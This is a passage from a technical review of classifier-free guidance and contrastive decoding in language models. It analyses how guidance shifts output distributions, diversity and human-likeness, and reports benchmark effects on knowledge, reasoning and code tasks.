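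Zhou and colleagues looked for another explanation by always choosing the top-ranked token in three such image models. With the prompt but no guidance, the models produced pictures of nearly a single color. Repeating earlier tokens scored highest both with and without the prompt, and subtracting one set of scores from the other removed this shared tendency. Using the difference alone, which is the limit of a very large guidance scale, produced overly complicated textures. Zhou and colleagues attribute the repetition to the many almost uniform patches in real images, and prove for a small one-layer network that it can arise even when training succeeds. Guidance therefore helps these models partly by canceling a tendency that has little to do with the prompt. The cause they identify is specific to images, and they note that text models of the same design work well without guidance.

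### Samples at the edge of a class

The sharpest results about strong guidance come from a case in which tilting should not change the conditional distribution. Chidambaram and colleagues consider two equally common classes of numbers, one in a positive interval and the other in a negative interval. Every number in the positive interval belongs to the positive class, so P(c|x) is 1 throughout that interval. Raising 1 to any power gives 1, so the tilted distribution is the ordinary conditional distribution at every guidance scale.

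Guidance nevertheless moves the samples. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that, once γ is large enough, almost all of them land in a strip at the outer edge of the positive interval, as far as possible from the other class. The strip narrows very slowly, and raising γ − 1 from 10 to 10,000 only halves the width that the theorem allows. If the classes are instead overlapping bell curves centered at −1 and 1, which have no outer edge, almost all samples exceed the square root of γ − 1, so they move outward without limit as γ grows.

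Tokens are not ordered along a line with an outer edge, so this theorem does not apply to text as it stands, but something similar happens. Suppose half of all letters are in French and half are in English, and the prompt asks for one in French. French letters begin with "Paris," or "Bonjour" equally often, and English letters begin with "Paris," or "Hello" equally often. The language of every complete letter is clear, so letters drawn from the tilted distribution begin with "Paris," half the time at any guidance scale.

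With the prompt, "Paris," and "Bonjour" each have a probability of 0.5. Without it, their probabilities are 0.5 and 0.25. Guidance therefore lowers the probability of "Paris," to 33% at γ = 2, 20% at γ = 3 and 6% at γ = 5. Both openings lead to equally French letters, but guidance favors the one that reveals the language immediately, which is the text equivalent of moving away from the other class.

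Chidambaram and colleagues also prove a theorem about errors in the model. During guided sampling, the number goes past the edge of the interval while it is still noisy, then returns. The model was trained on little data from that region, so its estimates there may be wrong, and an error can keep the number from returning. The theorem shows that for any permitted average error, however small, there are distributions and errors of that size for which strongly guided sampling almost always ends outside the data's range. It does not establish that every error has this effect, although the paper's abstract states the result more broadly.

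A language model has no such path through noise. If its probabilities were exact, guidance could never choose a token that people would never write after the prompt, because zero raised to any power above zero is still zero. Real models give every token at least a tiny probability. Suppose people never write a certain token at some point in a text, but the model gives it a probability of ε with the prompt and 1/R of that without it. If the prompt barely affects the sensible tokens, the bad token's weight catches up with their combined weight at about:

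γ = 1 + log(1/ε) / log R

For ε = 10^−8 and R = 10,000, this happens at γ = 3. If both of the bad token's probabilities were a hundred times smaller, it would happen at 3.5. A more accurate model thus allows a larger scale but does not remove the danger. As with the theorem, the direction of the error matters. If the prompt makes the bad token less likely relative to the sensible ones, guidance suppresses it. The plausibility constraint would exclude the token in either case. Even if every token is plausible, text produced under strong guidance may still not resemble human writing, because the sequence as a whole can be unusual.

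### Models that fill in masked text

The analysis by He and colleagues, which covers masked diffusion models, is the closest to language models. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in no fixed order. The theory assumes that the model's probabilities are exact and that simulating the process in steps adds no error.

He and colleagues prove that when there is only one blank to fill, guidance samples exactly from the tilted distribution. Guidance lowers the probability of tokens that could also have come from other classes, eventually to zero. It has no effect at any scale if no token belongs to more than one class. The model doesn't pass through intermediate values on the way to a token, so nothing here corresponds to the numbers crowding at the edge of an interval. With two blanks, the guided process no longer samples from the tilted distribution.

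Their formulas also show that the result depends on the order in which the tokens are written. A guided masked model tends to start with the position where the prompt matters more. In the two-token example, it fills the second position first 54% of the time. When it does, it chooses "a" 65% of the time. When it starts on the left, it chooses "a" 50% of the time, like an ordinary language model. Overall, it would choose "a" 58% of the time. The tilted distribution gives 62% for every order, because it depends only on the finished text.

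These results carry over to ordinary language models more directly than those for continuous images. Masked models and ordinary language models both choose among discrete tokens, and the gap appears as soon as there are two tokens. The assumption of exact probabilities is equally unrealistic for both. The effect on timing does not carry over. He and colleagues show that strong guidance makes a masked model approach its final distribution much faster, but a language model always writes one token per step.

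The difference in timing comes from leaving the guided weights unnormalized. *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion* (2025) found that this can substantially degrade the samples, and that normalizing improved results at every guidance strength tested. A language model has to normalize to draw a token. Normalization causes the missing factor, but omitting it would not produce the tilted distribution.

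### When guidance might do no harm

*Overshoot and Shrinkage in Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues, 2026), presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations, gives a more favorable result. They prove that guidance in diffusion models produces the "correct" distribution, meaning the ordinary conditional distribution p(x|c), if the data have enough dimensions (separate numbers per sample). In their setting, this distribution is practically the same as the tilted one, because the classes are so far apart that the class of nearly every sample can be identified from the sample itself.

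The main model has two bell-shaped clusters whose distance from each other grows with the number of dimensions. Early in sampling, guidance pushes the sample toward the requested class. Once the sample is clearly in one class, the predictions with and without the prompt agree, so guidance stops having an effect. The effect of the early push then fades, because the pull of the cluster itself is much stronger. In simulations with 200 dimensions, the spread of the samples was 1.00 at guidance scales of 1, 2.5 and 21. With 5 dimensions, it was 1.00, 0.85 and 0.83 at the same scales. These results are compatible with the proof that guided samples end up at the edge of an interval, because that proof was for one dimension.

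The result requires exact scores and a guidance scale that does not grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Pavasovic and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot explain why guidance improves real images, since guidance that leaves the distribution unchanged could not improve them. Standard guidance still reduced variety in their tests on image models, so at least one of the assumptions fails in practice.

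For text, half of this argument holds. After "Bonjour", a model will continue in French with or without the prompt, so guidance has little further effect. But the model's early choices stay in the text. At γ = 3, a letter of a thousand tokens begins with "Paris," just as rarely as a letter of ten. Many prompts also don't separate texts into distinct classes. Even a complete medical answer may not show whether it came with a cardiologist's byline, and the tilted distribution then differs from the ordinary one however long the answer is.

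The effect of guidance also depends on how accurate the unprompted model is. Pavasovic and colleagues assume that it models every class exactly. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, assume that it is a crude approximation, since image models produce much worse pictures without a prompt. In one example, the prompted model produces numbers clustered around −3 and 3, while the unprompted model produces a single cluster around 0. At γ = 3, the tilted distribution peaks at −9 and 9, values the prompted model almost never produces. Guided samples come close to this, with peaks a little beyond −8 and 8. Guidance magnifies the features that distinguish the prompted samples and, to a limited extent, pulls the samples toward a single point.

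The assumption that suits a language model depends on which two predictions the method combines. In classifier-free guidance, the unprompted run uses the same network and takes the text so far as input, so its prediction is rarely crude in this way. Contrastive decoding subtracts the predictions of a much smaller model, which is closer to the case Pfrommer and colleagues describe.

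## Whether guided text lies outside the human distribution

Guidance changes how often a model produces each text, but the result may still resemble human writing. Text can lie outside the human distribution in at least four senses:

- Support: nobody would write the text.
- Density: people write such texts, but much less often than guidance produces them.
- Diversity: a person could have written any one of the texts, but together they vary less than people's writing does.
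- Authorship: people write every part of the text, but no single writer would produce the whole.

### Text that nobody would write

With exact probabilities, guidance never produces text outside the support of the human distribution, which is the set of texts that people have some chance of writing. But this test is easy to pass, because somebody could type almost any string of characters, if only by accident. A more useful test is whether people would ever write the text in the situation that the prompt describes.

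Errors in a real model can let guidance produce text that fails this test, as the theorems about diffusion models showed in simpler settings. For example, guidance could break a word. Sanchez and colleagues ranked tokens by how much they gained from the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France". After the output "over the E", the top five were "BI", "Rowe", "ident", "Methodist" and "allah". The model continued with "iff", on the way to "Eiffel", but a high enough guidance scale would have favored one of those five.

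*How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) reports that when a sampler draws from very improbable tokens, the output becomes nonsensical, with grammatical errors and even changes of language. That work concerns ordinary samplers, but guidance can also make such tokens more likely.

The plausibility constraint keeps most of these tokens out, but a cutoff strict enough to block them also blocks some text that people do write. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) applies common cutoffs to 5,261 human-written texts and counts how often they exclude the token the writer chose.

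### Text that people write only rarely

Even exact guidance changes density, as it is meant to. Suppose a prompt asks for a text by an expert, and experts write three kinds. Ordinary texts make up 90%, and non-experts write just as many like them, so the implicit classifier gives each a 0.5 probability of coming from an expert. Another 9.9% are showy texts full of jargon and credentials, which the classifier gives 0.9. The last 0.1% are parodies that exaggerate the field's habits with such knowledge that hardly any non-expert could have written them, and the classifier gives these 0.999.

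The tilted distribution multiplies each share by the classifier's value raised to the power γ − 1, then rescales. At γ = 5, the weights before rescaling are 0.9 × 0.5⁴ = 0.056 for ordinary texts, 0.099 × 0.9⁴ = 0.065 for showy ones and 0.001 × 0.999⁴ = 0.001 for parodies.

| Kind of text | Implicit classifier | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 5 | γ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 90% | 83.3% | 46% | 0.01% |
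| Showy | 0.9 | 9.9% | 16.5% | 53% | 93% |
| Parody | 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 7% |

Experts write ordinary texts, showy texts and parodies, so all the guided texts here remain within the support of the experts' distribution. But at γ = 20, parodies are 68 times as common as they are among experts' texts, and ordinary texts are about 1/7,500 as common. Parodies overtake showy texts at a γ of about 45, and their share approaches 100% as γ grows further. Token-by-token guidance would produce the same shares if the kind of text could be identified from its first word.

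The formula doesn't measure quality. Suppose ordinary texts are right 90% of the time, showy ones are right 80% of the time, and parodies are never right. Accuracy then falls from 89% at γ = 1 to 84% at γ = 5 and 75% at γ = 20. If showy texts are instead right 95% of the time, accuracy rises from 90% to 92% at γ = 5, then falls to 89% at γ = 20 as parodies become more common. Guidance selects the texts that most clearly signal expertise, and whether those are the best depends on the subject and the guidance scale.

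Guidance also pulls continuations of the dragon sentence toward text that signals the prompt. Sanchez and colleagues print two continuations by GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. The unguided one mentions the dragon once more and then drifts into a story about the Nazi government. In the one guided at γ = 1.5, "dragon" appears 13 times in 15 sentences, sometimes without an article, as in "dragon screamed and cried in pain". The guided story stays closer to its opening, but few people would repeat the word that often.

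### When guidance moves text closer to people's

All this assumes that ordinary sampling gives the prompt as much weight as people would. In another example from Sanchez and colleagues, GPT4All, an open chatbot, was instructed to respond enthusiastically to a question about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consulting firm used Facebook data to influence an election. Ordinary sampling gave a neutral summary, as if the instruction were missing. At γ = 5, the answer began "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!" and described the firm as "essentially hacking people's brains".

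A person who had agreed to answer enthusiastically would be more likely to write something like the guided version. The model had given the instruction too little weight, and guidance corrected for this. In the simplest case, people's conditional distribution is proportional to p(x) · P(c|x) and the model's is proportional to p(x) · P(c|x)^0.5. Guidance at γ = 2 would then restore the human distribution exactly, and γ = 5 would overshoot it as much as γ = 2.5 does with an accurate model.

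This is a good argument for modest guidance on models that give their prompts too little weight. It doesn't determine which scale to use, because nobody knows the missing exponent, which probably varies between prompts and even tokens. One published sample also isn't enough to establish how often the correction works.

### A less varied collection of texts

A change in density can raise or lower diversity. In the expert example, the entropy over the three kinds of text rises from 0.48 bits at γ = 1 to 1.06 bits at γ = 5, because showy texts become about as common as ordinary ones. It then falls to 0.36 bits at γ = 20. Which effect dominates in real models has to be measured.

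Sanchez and colleagues compared next-token predictions with and without guidance from Falcon-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 32,902 examples from P3, a collection of prompts for many language tasks. The mean entropy was 4.7 with guidance and 5.4 without. This drop is roughly equivalent to halving the number of equally likely tokens if the figures use natural logarithms, or reducing it by 38% if they are in bits.

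They also compared the sets of most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. The guided and ordinary predictions shared about half of these tokens. A more concentrated prediction needs fewer tokens to reach 90%, so the guided set could share only half of the ordinary set without containing anything new. The overlap could therefore reflect a real change of vocabulary, simple narrowing, or some of each. In their code experiments, guidance helped less when a model had many attempts at each problem, which also suggests less variety.

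These comparisons use the model's ordinary output as the baseline, and that output is already narrower than human text. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, gave three families of open models the first three to five tokens of passages from the models' training data, then compared the next few tokens the models generated with those in the original passages. Their main measure estimates the number of distinguishable continuations, after allowing for differences between the openings.

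| Model family | Training data | Ordinary sampling | Always the top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 339 | 297 | 219 |
| Pythia | 263 | 242 | 176 |
| GPT-Neo | 260 | 239 | 179 |

Ordinary sampling therefore loses 8% to 12% of the variety even without guidance or a lowered temperature. The continuations were only two to four tokens long, so the loss over a whole document could be quite different.

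A model can lose variety while each of its texts still looks human. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, measured these two properties separately for five open models trained to follow instructions. They converted each response into a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. A model's response counted as inside the human region if it was near at least one human response. Coverage was the share of human responses with a model response nearby.

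The models' Harry Potter fan fiction was more typical than people's own. Of the models' passages, 97% fell inside the human region, compared with 90% of a fresh sample of human passages. But the models covered only 47% of the human passages, while the fresh human sample covered 89%. For the model with the best coverage, the missed passages more often had fragmentary prose or characters from outside the Harry Potter books.

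In a task that asks for unusual uses of an everyday object, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 increased coverage from 21% to 50% but reduced the share inside the human region from 97% to 92%. Yang and colleagues did not test guidance. It might behave differently, because in the expert example it moved text toward the showy edge of the human range, whereas a low temperature favors the center.

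Other measures give the opposite result. *SlopBench* (2026) scores vocabulary with MTLD, which is higher when a text repeats fewer of its words. In every domain, every model scored above the average of the matching human texts. For emails, where lengths were most comparable, people averaged 101.5 and the models ranged from 107.3 to 149.8. But MTLD measures variety within a text, not whether a model's texts resemble each other. Mistral Large had a middling vocabulary score but often reused openings.

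Recent models' texts still differ less from one another than human texts do, and this variation is what matters for comparing distributions. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) sorts machine-learning research ideas by the kind of opportunity they pursue. On a scale where 1 means an even spread over the categories, human ideas scored 0.95, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.70 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.68. About 45% of either model's ideas would have to move to another category to match the human proportions.

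### Text that no single writer would produce

With ordinary sampling, an exact model's first prediction averages over everyone who might have written in response to the prompt. Each token narrows the range of likely writers, and later predictions shift to match those who remain. The finished text has the mixture of habits that one person's text would have.

Guidance strengthens each habit separately, so a guided text can contain more of them than experts' texts usually do. Suppose there are 20 habits typical of experts, such as using a Latin term or citing a trial, and each appears in 20% of experts' texts and 10% of all texts, independently of the others. Suppose also that experts' texts are so rare that seeing several habits barely changes the unprompted prediction. Ordinary sampling then produces texts with 4 of the 20 habits on average, the same as experts' own texts. The average rises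 to 11 at γ = 3 and 17 at γ = 5.

Among real experts' texts, about one in 1,800 has 11 or more of the habits, and about one in 1.25 billion has 17 or more. At γ = 3, guided text includes each habit only 56% of the time, so the text looks strange only as a whole, because it combines the habits of several experts. In practice the effect would often be weaker, since an unprompted model will assign a higher probability to further signs of an expert once the text contains ten of them.

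Combining several people's contributions can also make a text better. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2025) compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions further trained as assistants. The assistants tended to gather into one long answer the information that a base model spreads over several responses. Lake and colleagues attribute most of the apparent loss of diversity in the assistants' answers to this and to the removal of irrelevant or unhelpful content. With examples and hints in the prompt, base models could produce answers about as similar to the assistants' answers as those were to each other. So even answers that read like the work of several people can be within the range of text a base model can produce, although an ordinary prompt rarely elicits them.

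### How a low temperature can help

A low temperature also takes text outside the human distribution. Suppose a text has 100 places where 90% of writers would choose the usual word, independently of their other choices. At a temperature near zero, the model chooses the usual word every time. Only about one human text in 38,000 would have the usual word in all 100 places, even though that is the most probable text. Samples from a distribution tend to be typical instead of maximally probable, and *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) attributes to this tendency a trade-off between the probability of generated text and its reward, a score meant to reflect human preferences.

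The clearest evidence that such a departure can be useful comes from chess. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the next character in records of games from Lichess, an online chess server. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The training data contained moves and results but no ratings, and the researchers did not give the models the rules.

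Each model then played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, a chess program. At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. In such rating systems, a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95%.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that ordinary sampling cannot beat the best player's average result in their theoretical setting, where every player is equally likely to supply each move. This is because an exact model gives each move the average of the probabilities that the players give it. A low temperature acts as a majority vote. If 40% of weak players find the best move and the rest divide evenly among six different blunders, ordinary sampling plays the best move 40% of the time and a temperature near zero plays it every time. In a game with ten such positions,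 a player with those odds would get them all right about once in 9,500 games. Hardly any weak player would therefore play the low-temperature model's whole game, even though weak players often make each of its moves.

The experiments fit this explanation. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, with much larger gains in some positions. We would expect this pattern if the lower temperature mainly prevented occasional blunders. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players' moves were too alike, and found that moves in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose. Lowering the temperature works like taking a vote, so it doesn't help when the most common move is a mistake. If 40% of players make the same blunder and 30% find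 the best move, the model will blunder every time at a low temperature.

Zhang and colleagues stress that their results show the removal of errors and are not evidence that a model could find solutions that a human expert couldn't. Lower temperatures also improved answers on a reading-comprehension test, so the benefit isn't confined to chess.

If the prompt names a grandmaster, guidance favors moves that a grandmaster is more likely to make than players in general, rather than taking a vote among players. An obvious recapture that all players make gets no boost, however good it is, while a sacrifice that only grandmasters attempt gets a large one. The sacrifice might be brilliant, or it might be sound only for someone who can play the next ten moves correctly. The chess result therefore shows that leaving the human distribution can improve performance, but it is not evidence that guidance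 will do so.

### Models that have already left

Most models in use today no longer imitate human writing even with ordinary sampling, because developers post-train them, for instance on examples of helpful answers and people's choices between answers. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave base models and their post-trained versions the same human-written openings from essays, news, fiction, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original.

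Pangram, the most accurate AI-text detector tested, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. Human text shared the most word sequences with a large collection of text from before 2023, followed by base-model text and then post-trained text, whose shared sequences were also shorter than the base models'. A detector responds to style and can be wrong about who wrote a text, but the two kinds of model came from the same families and continued the same openings, so post-training is the likely cause of the difference.

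*Verbalized Sampling*, a 2026 submission to the International Conference on Learning Representations, proposes that variety is lost because people who rate answers tend to prefer familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, they gave higher helpfulness ratings to answers with higher probability under base models. Under the standard theory of training on such ratings, this preference raises the base model's probabilities to a power above 1. Among equally good answers, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature.

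Post-training and guidance change text differently, however. Sanchez and colleagues expected guidance to resemble instruction tuning, a form of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The guided base model and the instruction-tuned version of Falcon-7B had similar entropies, but their likely tokens were largely different. Their perplexities also differed. Perplexity is high when a model gives a text a low probability. Across the test prompts, the instruction-tuned model's perplexity correlated more strongly with the ordinary base model's (0.83) than with the guided model's (0.70). The two methods agreed most on long, specific questions and least on vague ones, such as how to start a garden on a balcony.

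Post-training already moves a model away from the human distribution, and applying guidance moves it further. Suppose 1% of people's answers to some question begin with praise for the question, and post-training raises this to 20%. If guidance then raises it to 60%, the density ratio is 3 relative to the model's unguided output, but 60 relative to what people write.

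## Effects on accuracy in knowledge, reasoning and code

As the chess models showed, text that people would rarely write can be more accurate than what they usually write. In 2023, Sanchez and colleagues ran the first broad test of whether guidance improves accuracy, using 15 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA families. Current models are far more capable, so the scores are useful mainly for showing which tasks guidance helps or harms.

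### Questions with short answers

The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the smallest and largest LLaMA models on nine benchmarks, without guidance (γ = 1) and with it (γ = 1.5).

| Benchmark | Task | 7B, γ = 1 | 7B, γ = 1.5 | 65B, γ = 1 | 65B, γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 73.6 | 81.3 | 79.1 | 84.0 |
| SciQ | Answer science questions | 66.3 | 75.4 | 95.1 | 96.6 |
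| ARC-easy | Answer easier school science questions | 52.5 | 58.9 | 79.7 | 84.2 |
| ARC-challenge | Answer harder ones | 41.5 | 43.9 | 55.6 | 59.0 |
| HellaSwag | Choose a sensible continuation | 73.0 | 76.9 | 84.1 | 86.3 |
| PiQA | Apply physical common sense | 77.4 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 82.6 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes or no about a passage | 73.1 | 71.8 | 84.8 | 83.0 |
| WinoGrande | Work out what an ambiguous sentence refers to | 67.1 | 65.5 | 77.4 | 76.1 |
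| TriviaQA | Answer general-knowledge questions from memory | 56.0 | 52.7 | 73.3 | 71.8 |

With guidance, all 15 models improved on LAMBADA, by between 5 and 15 percentage points. LLaMA-7B scored 81.3%, the best published score in June 2023 for a model given no worked examples. Google's PaLM-540B, which has 77 times as many parameters, had scored 77.9%. On WinoGrande, all 15 models got worse, by 0.8 to 2.7 points, and Sanchez and colleagues could not explain why. On TriviaQA, guidance lowered the accuracy of every model that scored above 20% without it, but of none that scored below 20%.

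These results suggest that guidance makes better use of the prompt but adds no knowledge. The last word of a LAMBADA passage depends on the passage, and guidance favors words that the passage makes more likely. A TriviaQA answer has to come from the model's memory, which guidance can't add to because it only combines the same model's predictions with and without the prompt. Guidance can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, because it penalizes answers that are likely even without the question. Suppose the right answer is "Paris", with a probability of 0.5 with the question and 0.01 without it, while "Lyon" has 0.3 and 0.001. At γ = 1.5, "Paris" gets a weight of 0.5 × √50 = 3.5 and "Lyon" gets 0.3 × √300 = 5.2, so the wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one.

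However, ARC-easy also tests knowledge, and nearly every model gained several points on it. All four LLaMA models lost accuracy on BoolQ, which supplies a passage with each question. The scoring method may explain part of this. A program that ranks answer options by probability unfairly favors options in common words, and dividing by the unprompted probability reduces that advantage.

With only two possible answers, guidance may not strengthen the prompt at all. Sanchez and colleagues kept the prompt's last token in the unprompted run. If every prompt ends with the same token, such as a colon, that run gives "yes" and "no" the same probabilities for every question. Let L be the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "yes" and "no" with the prompt, and L₀ the same quantity without it. The guided model prefers "yes" when:

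γL − (γ − 1)L₀ > 0, or L > L₀(γ − 1)/γ

At γ = 1.5, the cutoff moves from 0 to L₀/3 for every question, regardless of the passage. This would help a model that favors one answer too strongly and could harm a well-balanced one. The BoolQ scores are consistent with this, as the smallest GPT-2 model's score rose from 48.7% to 57.0% while those of the much stronger LLaMA models fell.

### The comparison with a model twice the size

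Because of the second pass, a model with guidance takes about as much computation to run as an unguided model with twice as many parameters. Sanchez and colleagues claim in their abstract that guidance brings improvements equivalent to doubling the model's size. To test this, they plotted accuracy against computation per token, fitted one curve to the guided models and another to the unguided ones, and checked whether the curves differed.

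"Stay on Topic with Classifier-Free Guidance" compares guidance with doubling a model's size on nine benchmarks, and reports no significant difference on five of them at a threshold of 0.01. Guidance did better on LAMBADA and SciQ, and doubling the model's size did better on WinoGrande and TriviaQA. The two are therefore roughly equivalent on average across tasks, but a user can't expect this to hold for any particular task.

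Failing to find a difference among 15 models is also only weak evidence that there is none. The difference on HellaSwag narrowly missed the threshold, with a p-value of 0.012. The curve for guidance used the best scale for each model, which somewhat overstates how well guidance would work for a user who had to pick a scale in advance.

With guidance at γ = 1.5, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model scored higher than the unguided 2.8-billion-parameter one on LAMBADA (72.7% versus 64.6%), SciQ and ARC-easy. It scored lower on the other six benchmarks, including TriviaQA (15.9% versus 22.1%).

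The smaller model with guidance also needs less memory for short texts, since it stores fewer parameters. But it has to keep intermediate results for two contexts, and the memory for these grows with the length of the text. Let P be the memory for the smaller model's parameters, C the memory it needs per token of context, and C′ the larger model's memory per token. For a text of S tokens, guidance needs P + 2CS and the larger model needs 2P + C′S. Guidance therefore uses less memory when S is below P/(2C − C′). If P is 14 gigabytes, C is 0.5 megabytes and C′ is 0.75 megabytes, the larger model needs less memory beyond 56,000 tokens.

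### Chains of reasoning

Guidance has more chances to change the result when an answer is longer. Sanchez and colleagues tested guidance with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They used two open models, WizardLM-30B and Guanaco-65B, and two datasets, GSM8K (school-level math problems) and AQuA (algebra questions).

With guidance, more responses ended in an answer the scoring program could read. Accuracy rose at low guidance scales but fell above γ = 1.5. Nearly all responses still had readable answers at those higher scales, so the reasoning had become worse.

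The gain in accuracy at low scales may come from more responses having a readable answer, rather than from better reasoning. For example, if 80% of responses have a readable answer and 60% of those answers are right, accuracy is 48%. If guidance raises the readable share to 95% and 60% of those answers are still right, accuracy rises to 57%. If a higher scale raises the readable share to 97% but only 45% of those answers are right, accuracy falls to about 44%.

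### Code, and the loss of rare solutions

HumanEval has 164 Python programming tasks, each with automatic tests. Its main measure, pass@k, is the share of tasks where at least one of k attempts passes the tests. The table gives the results for CodeGen-350M, a small code model, at a temperature of 0.2.

| γ | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 17.0% | 22.0% |
| 1.1 | 11.8% | 18.1% | 20.1% |
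| 1.25 | 11.4% | 17.3% | 18.9% |
| 1.5 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 18.3% |
| 1.75 | 10.3% | 16.0% | 18.2% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 14.6% | 17.6% |

A little guidance helped when the model had one attempt at each task. With a hundred attempts, even γ = 1.1 reduced the number of tasks solved, and at γ = 2 the model failed about seven of the 36 tasks it could solve without guidance. Sanchez and colleagues found that the model had a small chance of solving many tasks without guidance and no chance of solving them with it.

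A small change at each token can have this effect. Suppose a model solves a hard task in 1% of attempts. Its chance of solving the task at least once in a hundred attempts (pass@100) is then 63%. If the solution depends on ten unusual choices and guidance makes each of them 20% less likely, the success rate per attempt falls to 0.11% and pass@100 falls to 10%. Guidance might also raise the success rate on an easier task from 50% to 60%. That improves pass@1 but not pass@100, because a hundred attempts would have solved the easier task anyway. A quantilizer that draws many samples and keeps the best ones relies on rare successes like those on the hard task.

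Changing the temperature affected CodeGen-350M more than guidance did. At a temperature of 0.8, its pass@1 was 7.2% without guidance and at most 8.3% with it. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 without guidance raised pass@1 to 11.0%. With a hundred attempts per task, the best combination tested was a temperature of 0.8 without guidance, which solved 29.4% of the tasks.

The results for CodeGen-2B are more favorable. At a temperature of 0.6, guidance at γ = 1.5 raised pass@1 from 15.9% to 18.3% and pass@100 from 36.5% to 40.1%. Guidance therefore doesn't always remove rare solutions, though at γ = 2 both measures fell below their values without guidance. The conference version of the paper prints the same 54 figures for a model with 6 billion parameters. This is almost certainly a mistake, so the paper gives no reliable evidence about the larger model.

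Sanchez and colleagues found that most of the prompts they tried worked best at scales below 2, whereas image generators commonly use scales of 3 to 5. They suggest this is partly because, in text, raising the highest logit changes the probabilities of all the other tokens.

### Guidance on reasoning models

In *Less is More*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested guidance on five more recent models, which write much longer chains of thought. They used γ = 1.5 and the negative prompt "OUTPUT ERROR", and compared guidance with their own method, Minimal Test-Time Intervention (MTI). MTI applies guidance only where the model is uncertain, as measured by the entropy of its next-token prediction. In the main tests, every method used greedy decoding, which always picks the top-ranked token. The table gives the average of seven scores on knowledge, science, math and code, with MTI's entropy threshold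 set to 0.5.

| Model | No guidance | Guidance at every token | MTI | Tokens guided by MTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 61.7 | 65.2 | 71.0 | 22% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 66.8 | 67.7 | 68.5 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.4 | 79.4 | 82.8 | 31% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.3 | 82.5 | 85.3 | 33% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7 | 86.0 | 89.6 | 31% |

Guidance at every token helped the weakest model the most and lowered all seven of the strongest model's scores. Qwen3-8B's results on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math problems, suggest that the harm comes from guiding low-entropy tokens. The model is already confident about these tokens, so guidance has little to correct and can disrupt a sound argument. Averaged over eight runs with random sampling, the model scored 73.75% without guidance and 73.34% with guidance at every token, a difference of one answer in 240. Guiding only tokens with an entropy of at most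 1.5 lowered the score to 71.67%, while guiding only those above 1.5 raised it to 78.34%.

MTI's largest gain was on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, where it raised DeepSeek-R1-7B's score from 29% to 52%. The model had scored low with greedy decoding because it kept repeating itself. This gain accounts for about a third of MTI's average gain on that model. As with the image models that produced nearly uniform pictures, the subtraction removed a tendency to repeat that had little to do with the prompt.

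To save memory, MTI's second run uses the question and the text so far, with "OUTPUT ERROR" added at the end. Guidance usually amplifies the effect of the prompt, but both of MTI's runs include the question, so the subtraction amplifies the effect of leaving out those two words. MTI's success is evidence for guiding uncertain tokens, but not for giving a prompt more weight than ordinary conditioning does.

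### LoopCD and the noisy amateur

*Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, credits contrastive decoding with improving reasoning by preventing abstract reasoning errors and making models less likely to copy parts of the input. To show that a gain comes from subtracting a weaker prediction, an experiment has to rule out that almost any disturbance of the model's probabilities would help as much.

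Yu, So and Park (2026) included such a control in *LoopCD*. They worked with looped language models, which pass each token through the same layers repeatedly before predicting the next one. Their method subtracts a fraction λ of the log-probabilities after an early pass from those after the last pass, so the early pass serves as the amateur. At λ = 0.3, the method ranks tokens in the same order as guidance would at γ = 1.43.

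The control, NoiseCD, creates its amateur by adding random noise to the model's final internal state. The table compares the methods on two models, Huginn, which makes 32 passes, and Ouro, which makes four. It includes two versions of LoopCD, one with the best settings for each benchmark and one with fixed settings for each model.

| Method | Huginn, GSM8K | Huginn, HumanEval | Ouro, GSM8K | Ouro, HumanEval |
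|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 33.2 | 24.4 | 78.7 | 69.5 |
| MTI | 33.5 | 25.0 | 76.9 | 70.7 |
| NoiseCD | 33.4 | 23.8 | 77.0 | 72.0 |
| LoopCD, best settings | 36.6 | 30.5 | 81.1 | 74.4 |
| LoopCD, fixed settings | 36.4 | 30.5 | 79.8 | 71.3 |

On Huginn, using noise as the amateur barely changed the GSM8K and HumanEval scores, while using the early pass raised both. The improvement held across four random starting states, averaging 2.9 points on GSM8K and 7.2 on HumanEval.

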